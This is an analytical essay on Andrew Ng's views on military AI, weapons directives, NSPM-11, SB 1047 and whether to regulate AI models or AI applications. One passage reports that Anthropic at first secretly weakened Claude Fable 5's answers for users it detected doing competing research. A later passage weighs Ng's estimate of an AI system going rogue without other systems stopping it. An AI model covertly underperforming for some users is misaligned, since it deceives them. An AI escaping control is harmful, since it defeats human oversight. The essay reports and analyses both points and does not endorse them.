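Ng might still object to how Anthropic went about it. He wants civilian oversight of military AI, but he probably didn't mean oversight by company executives, since they aren't elected. One can agree with both exceptions and still think the government should have imposed them.

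Any claim about which side Ng took would be a guess. The 6 March 2026 issue of The Batch covered the dispute, but his signed letter opening the issue was about Context Hub, a tool that gives AI coding agents up-to-date documentation.

According to the editorial note in that issue, Congress is "responsible for making rules" to protect Americans from mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The note also said that laws setting "appropriate limits" on uses of AI would prevent conflicts between the government and AI developers. The note is unsigned, though it is consistent with Ng's call for civilian oversight. It does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and a law could protect people in other ways, such as by requiring tests or human approval.

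There are good reasons to prefer legislation. Google could drop its pledge whenever it liked, and when Anthropic held to its terms, the Pentagon turned to a competitor. A law would bind the military whichever company it bought from, and a new defense secretary could not cancel it. But the Brennan Center says Congress has done very little about military AI. A Senate panel approved some rules in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law. For now, most limits come from the executive branch.

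### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last updated in 2023, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive sets out how the department develops, tests and approves such weapons. Senior officials must review whether a proposed weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

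The directive's standard is weaker than it may sound. It does not ban autonomous weapons or necessarily require a person to approve each target. The Brennan Center says that broader human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may be enough to meet it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

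Judging by Horowitz's account, a stricter rule would be difficult. Around 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, including the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships. If too many missiles approach at once, an operator can switch it to automatic so that it selects targets itself. Approving every shot would take a person too long to save the ship. Horowitz adds that commanders remain responsible for any use of force under the laws of war and separate Pentagon policy, whether the weapon is autonomous or "a bow and arrow".

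That argument works well for shooting down missiles at sea but less well for bombing buildings. It also depends on the Pentagon following its own rules and being able to check its own weapons. The Brennan Center reports that the department has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing and closed most of its civilian-protection programs.

Another gap in the directive matters more for Ng's objection. The directive is a policy on weapon systems, while software such as Maven recommends targets to people who then decide what to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring the software under the directive's review, but reviewers would still have to examine how it presents its recommendations, or they would miss the problem Ng described.

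### The 2026 memorandum and the understanding with China

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also contains safeguards that Ng could accept. Agencies must test their AI systems and may not use them for unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain accountable for meeting these obligations. The memorandum does not set its own requirement for human judgment.

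The memorandum is much stricter with suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, materially modify or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, take this to cover AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not state this outright, and a written restriction is different from the ability to turn a system off, but after the dispute with Anthropic a supplier would be unwise to rely on that difference.

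The president gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned the short deadline in a June letter to Hegseth. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including by systems that only recommend targets. He also warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents involving "hastily fielded systems".

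By the American account, there is now an understanding with China too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that people should always have a part in military decisions that use AI. He made the remark to CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as calling the agreement "very important".

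The understanding could matter a lot, because each country's main reason for handing decisions to machines is the fear that the other will do so first. But an agreement that Bessent described in a television interview is much weaker than a treaty with inspections. His wording, that humans should "always be involved", also doesn't specify how much they must do. It covers both an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target on a screen and one who spends an hour checking it against fresh intelligence.

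## Why he would regulate uses of AI and not models

In the February 2025 interview in which he backed military AI, Ng also said he was grateful that two attempts to regulate AI were gone: California's bill SB 1047 and President Biden's October 2023 executive order.

Ng supports application-level regulation, which applies to a particular use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or targeting, regardless of which model is used. He objects to model-level regulation, which applies to a model because of its size, cost or capability, whatever people use it for. SB 1047 and the most contested part of Biden's order regulated models.

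### SB 1047

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to work out whether a model could enable "critical harms", such as a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage, and take precautions. They would also have needed a way to shut down the copies they controlled and would have had to certify that they were complying.

Ng wrote to his readers at least twice to oppose the bill. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he argued that it could make developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, which no developer can fully prevent. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Ng pointed out that nobody knew how to stop users from retraining such a model to remove its safeguards.

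His July letter, which opened the issue *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions* (2024), was about compliance. Developers would have had to describe the harms a model might cause, under penalty of perjury, when even leading researchers were unsure what those harms were. An unelected five-person board could have charged developers fees and changed the point at which a modified model came under its supervision. A large company can pay lawyers and auditors to handle compliance, but many open-source contributors have no revenue.

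Supporters replied that the bill addressed concrete dangers, such as AI that helps people create new pathogens or shut down an electric grid. Before passing it in August 2024, legislators softened it by removing the perjury penalty and requiring only reasonable care from developers. Ng had already worried that a jury might decide years later what had been reasonable. That uncertainty is a drawback, but car makers and drug companies face it too.

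Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that he took his responsibility to regulate the industry seriously, and he praised other bills on risks such as deepfakes and threats to privacy. One of his objections, close to Ng's, was that the bill singled out large, expensive models without considering whether people were using them in high-risk settings.

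### Biden's order and the Defense Production Act

Biden's order required developers to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was lower for models trained on biological sequences, according to The Batch's news item *White House Moves to Regulate AI*.

Biden imposed these duties without a new law by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the act's main powers are poorly suited to disputes about AI because Congress wrote them with steel mills and tank factories in mind. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

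Ng objected to the use of the act. The day after Biden signed the order, Ng (2023) posted on X that presidents typically reserve the act for war or national emergencies, and that using it here "distorts AI through the lens of security". According to a summary of the post in Data Science Central's *We are seeing a bunch of AI regulatory announcements*, he thought it was a mistake to conflate the safety of civilian AI with that of military AI. He also opposed the computing threshold, because computers improve so quickly that small companies would eventually cross it.

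This complaint is in tension with his later remark that competing with China is the key to American AI safety, which also treats AI as a security issue. Ng could say that national security is a good reason to build AI for the armed forces but not to supervise everyone who trains a large model. That position is coherent, but he would then have to show that the supervision does little for security.

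The editorial note in The Batch was milder than his post. It said there was "much good" in the order but called foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to specific tasks, "the wrong focus".

### Electric motors and guided bombs

Ng usually uses an electric motor to explain the difference between a technology and its applications. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the motor is a technology that becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. That might reduce the number of guided bombs, but it would also eliminate blenders and dialysis machines. He would rather have lawmakers assess each application and, if necessary, ban whole classes of them, "like certain types of munitions".

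Ng had made the same argument to the US Senate in December 2023. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he pointed out that weak and powerful motors can both drive an armed drone, so horsepower is a bad measure of danger. He wanted governments to regulate weapons, medical devices and biological products, but not motors.

The motor comparison therefore gives no special protection to military AI. If anything, weapons are among the applications he would regulate first.

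His Senate statement also proposed stricter rules for products that reach more people. This makes sense for social media, where false information spreads further on a site with 100 million users than on one with 100. But the number of users is a poor measure of a weapon's risk, since a targeting system may have only 20. Ng's other measure, whether lives depend on the application, works much better for weapons.

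### One model that inspects crops and picks targets

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models that can interpret images and video, in early 2026. One of them, with 9 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a laptop, according to The Batch, and its license lets anyone use it for free.

A farmer might use this model to find diseased plants in drone photographs, and an army might use it to find armored vehicles. Each would probably train it further on their own pictures, but both would start from the same file. The table shows what each kind of rule might require.

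| | Model-level rule | Application-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | If the model is above the threshold: report its training, test it for dangerous abilities and guard against misuse | Nothing for publishing the model, but duties if the company sells a crop or targeting system |
| Farmer | Nothing directly, though the developer might decide not to release the model | Follow the rules on drone flights and pesticides |
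| Military | Nothing about how it chooses targets | Test the system in realistic conditions, check that its use is legal, and have a responsible person judge each decision to kill |

A threshold like Biden's would almost certainly not cover this model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a small piece of text or image), so a model with 9 billion parameters would need nearly 2 quadrillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Developers typically use tens of trillions. The threshold would impose no duties on the developer, even if the army used the model to select people to kill.

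The example supports Ng, but models and their uses are harder to separate in practice. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* points out that private developers do not consider possible military uses when they design their products, and that experts disagree about how easily armed forces can adapt them. An army that wants a reliable targeting system may need details about the model's original training that only the developer has. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the training data for Qwen3.5.

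### Ng's letters of 2026

On 27 March 2026, about a month into the war with Iran, Ng wrote that he found AI-enabled warfare "alarming". But his letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), was mainly about how other people would use the subject to raise alarm about AI. A British group had tested messages meant to do this and found that warnings of human extinction largely failed, while messages about warfare and the environment resonated more. Ng expected a flood of messages about both.

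Ng accused some organizations of looking for messages that would turn the public against AI, and big AI companies of exaggerating its dangers to block open-source competitors. He said he considers whether critics are consistent as well as whether their arguments are good. Motives can justify checking a claim more carefully, but a message that does well in a survey can still be true. Ng agrees that this subject deserves serious attention.

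Ng's business interests may also have influenced his position. When he campaigned against SB 1047 in July 2024, he was on Amazon's board, as The Batch disclosed at the time. Amazon sells cloud services to the US military and had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

In the March letter, Ng supported limits on applications that harm people, whether or not they use AI. He also backed a White House proposal for federal preemption, which would override state laws that limit AI development. He feared that a bad law in one state could hold back development in all 50. States would still control zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI.

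This fits his distinction fairly well, because the proposal targets laws on developing AI. It would have little effect on warfare, which states do not control. He did not name any military use he would restrict.

In mid-2026, Ng criticized some of the restrictions Anthropic had placed on the use of Claude Fable 5 when it released the model. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), he wrote that the limits on hacking and bioweapons seemed justified, but he objected to a ban on using the model to build competing language models. He was particularly critical because Anthropic had at first secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing such research.

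The US government then required a license for any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 worldwide. Ng opposed the export controls and said he didn't think the company had built "anything like a bomb". He expected other countries, including American allies, to look for AI that nobody could take away from them.

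That prediction matters to his case for arming democracies, because an ally at war cannot safely depend on a model that the US government can withdraw overnight. The ally can keep using an open-weight model indefinitely, but its enemy can use the same model.

### Open models reach enemies too

Ng suspected in 2022 that Russian drones ran open-source software, which makes his position harder to defend. He argues that enemies will get AI anyway, but open release is one of the ways they get it.

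In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng described Americans who want to slow the release of open-source AI to keep it from adversaries. He said he would hate to see it "used to wage unjust wars", but that slowing AI progress would sacrifice too much, because the good uses far outweigh the bad ones.

Even if he is right about AI as a whole, that doesn't settle whether a developer should release a particular model. An older, weaker model might give farmers and doctors most of the benefit.

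One of Ng's better replies is that democracies' own armed forces depend on open-source software, which is in more than 96 percent of civilian and military codebases, according to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. Another is that American restrictions would not stop Chinese companies from releasing models such as Qwen3.5, which engineers in Russia can download as easily as Americans can. Gardels reports in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that Ng worries that China is spreading open models around the world while American companies mostly keep theirs closed.

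These replies are convincing for the small vision models that drones use. They are weaker for an open-weight model with abilities that no other released model has, since its developer could still make a difference by delaying the release.

### Laws that leave out the military

Rules on the uses of AI can limit military AI only if they apply to the military, and civilian laws often do not. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng praised the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, for how it treated uses such as sorting job applications. But Article 2 of the final Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells hiring software therefore has duties under the Act that a company selling targeting software to an army does not.

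EU governments exempted the military because they wanted to keep control over national security. They could have exempted it from rules on models just as easily, so the exemption is not a flaw in Ng's distinction between uses and models. Armed forces also remain bound by the laws of war.

Ng's approach requires rules for military applications, but he has said much less about these than about civilian ones. He has called for a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography and for more transparency from large online platforms. For weapons, he has asked for oversight and strict procedures but has not proposed a law.

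Another approach starts with developers. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) treats responsible innovation as a first step toward reducing these risks. Ng could support that as a voluntary practice, but if safety depends only on the application, a developer has little reason to consider military uses.

### Nuclear weapons as a comparison

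Ng's 2022 letter proposed procedures for automated weapons similar to those for nuclear weapons. Yet on 28 August 2026 he told Marina Mogilko, host of the podcast *Silicon Valley Girl*, that comparing AI to nuclear weapons "has no basis in fact". He was accusing leading AI companies of spreading fear to win regulations that favor them. NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview with long English excerpts, includes the remark, and the newsletter The AI Corner also quotes it.

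The two positions do not conflict, because on the podcast he was talking about AI as a technology, while in 2022 he was talking about how people should authorize the use of one application, automated weapons. People can borrow a practice from another field without believing the two fields are alike, as surgeons did when they adopted checklists from pilots.

However, "no basis in fact" goes too far. In his Senate statement, Ng criticized a 2023 declaration by the Center for AI Safety as a "highly questionable analogy" with nuclear weapons. The declaration called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It compared how serious the risks are, so Ng's reply that AI helps people make decisions while nuclear weapons "blow up cities" does not answer it.

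Ng gave a better answer in the same statement, with a hypothetical estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue at under 0.1 percent. He put the chances that other AI systems fail to stop it and that it gains the means to kill everyone at under 1 percent each. Multiplying the three gives at most 1 in 10 million.

Ng called his assumptions debatable, and the result depends heavily on them. If one system goes rogue because of a flaw in how everyone trains AI, the others may share the flaw and fail to stop it. Changing the last two figures to 50 and 20 percent raises the estimate to 1 in 10,000. Military AI could affect the final figure in particular, because Ng relied on the safeguards around weapons, which may weaken as armed forces connect more weapons to AI.

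### When the model itself is dangerous

Ng wrote in 2024 that safety is a property of applications and not of models. Regulating applications works well for farmers, hospitals and armies, which governments can find and inspect, but badly for a criminal who downloads a model to break into a bank. The break-in is already illegal, and the police may learn of it only after the money is stolen.

In 2023 Ng expected AI that finds flaws in software to favor defenders, who can fix the flaws, though he recognized that a hostile state might have better AI than a regional bank. By June 2026 he was more worried, because Anthropic's Mythos model had become much better at finding flaws. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), he called the danger "a legitimate risk". He still expected defenders to benefit in the long run, but thought attackers could do a lot of harm before defenders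 caught up.

Ng accepted an executive order that set up a way for developers to voluntarily share their leading models with the government. He called it a "close call" but a reasonable compromise. He remained wary of going further, and compared excessive AI rules to American state laws that require hundreds of hours of training before someone can braid hair for a living.

This is a real concession, because officials who examine a model before anyone has built a product with it are looking at the model's abilities, which Ng had said regulators should not focus on. The limits on hacking and bioweapons that he accepted in Fable 5 are also safeguards on a model. He can reply that he opposed only burdensome, compulsory rules, and that voluntary measures do not shut out small developers.

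He can also point to other places to stop an attack. Even with AI's help, making a bioweapon takes laboratory work and several difficult steps. He told the Senate he would support reasonable regulations to "choke off paths" to one. There are fewer places to stop a cyberattack, since the attacker may need little more than a computer and an internet connection.

On the podcast, Ng compared AI safety to aviation. Early airplanes crashed and killed people, but engineers learned to control them well enough that most passengers now feel safe. He said developers should likewise increase AI's capabilities carefully and test it in controlled environments. But aviation regulators also certify engines separately from aircraft, which is closer to regulating motors than Ng would like. He could fairly answer that an AI model has thousands of uses, unlike an aircraft engine, which has one.

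Regulators can ground every airplane of a type after a crash, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Any rule meant to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it therefore has to apply before the model is released.
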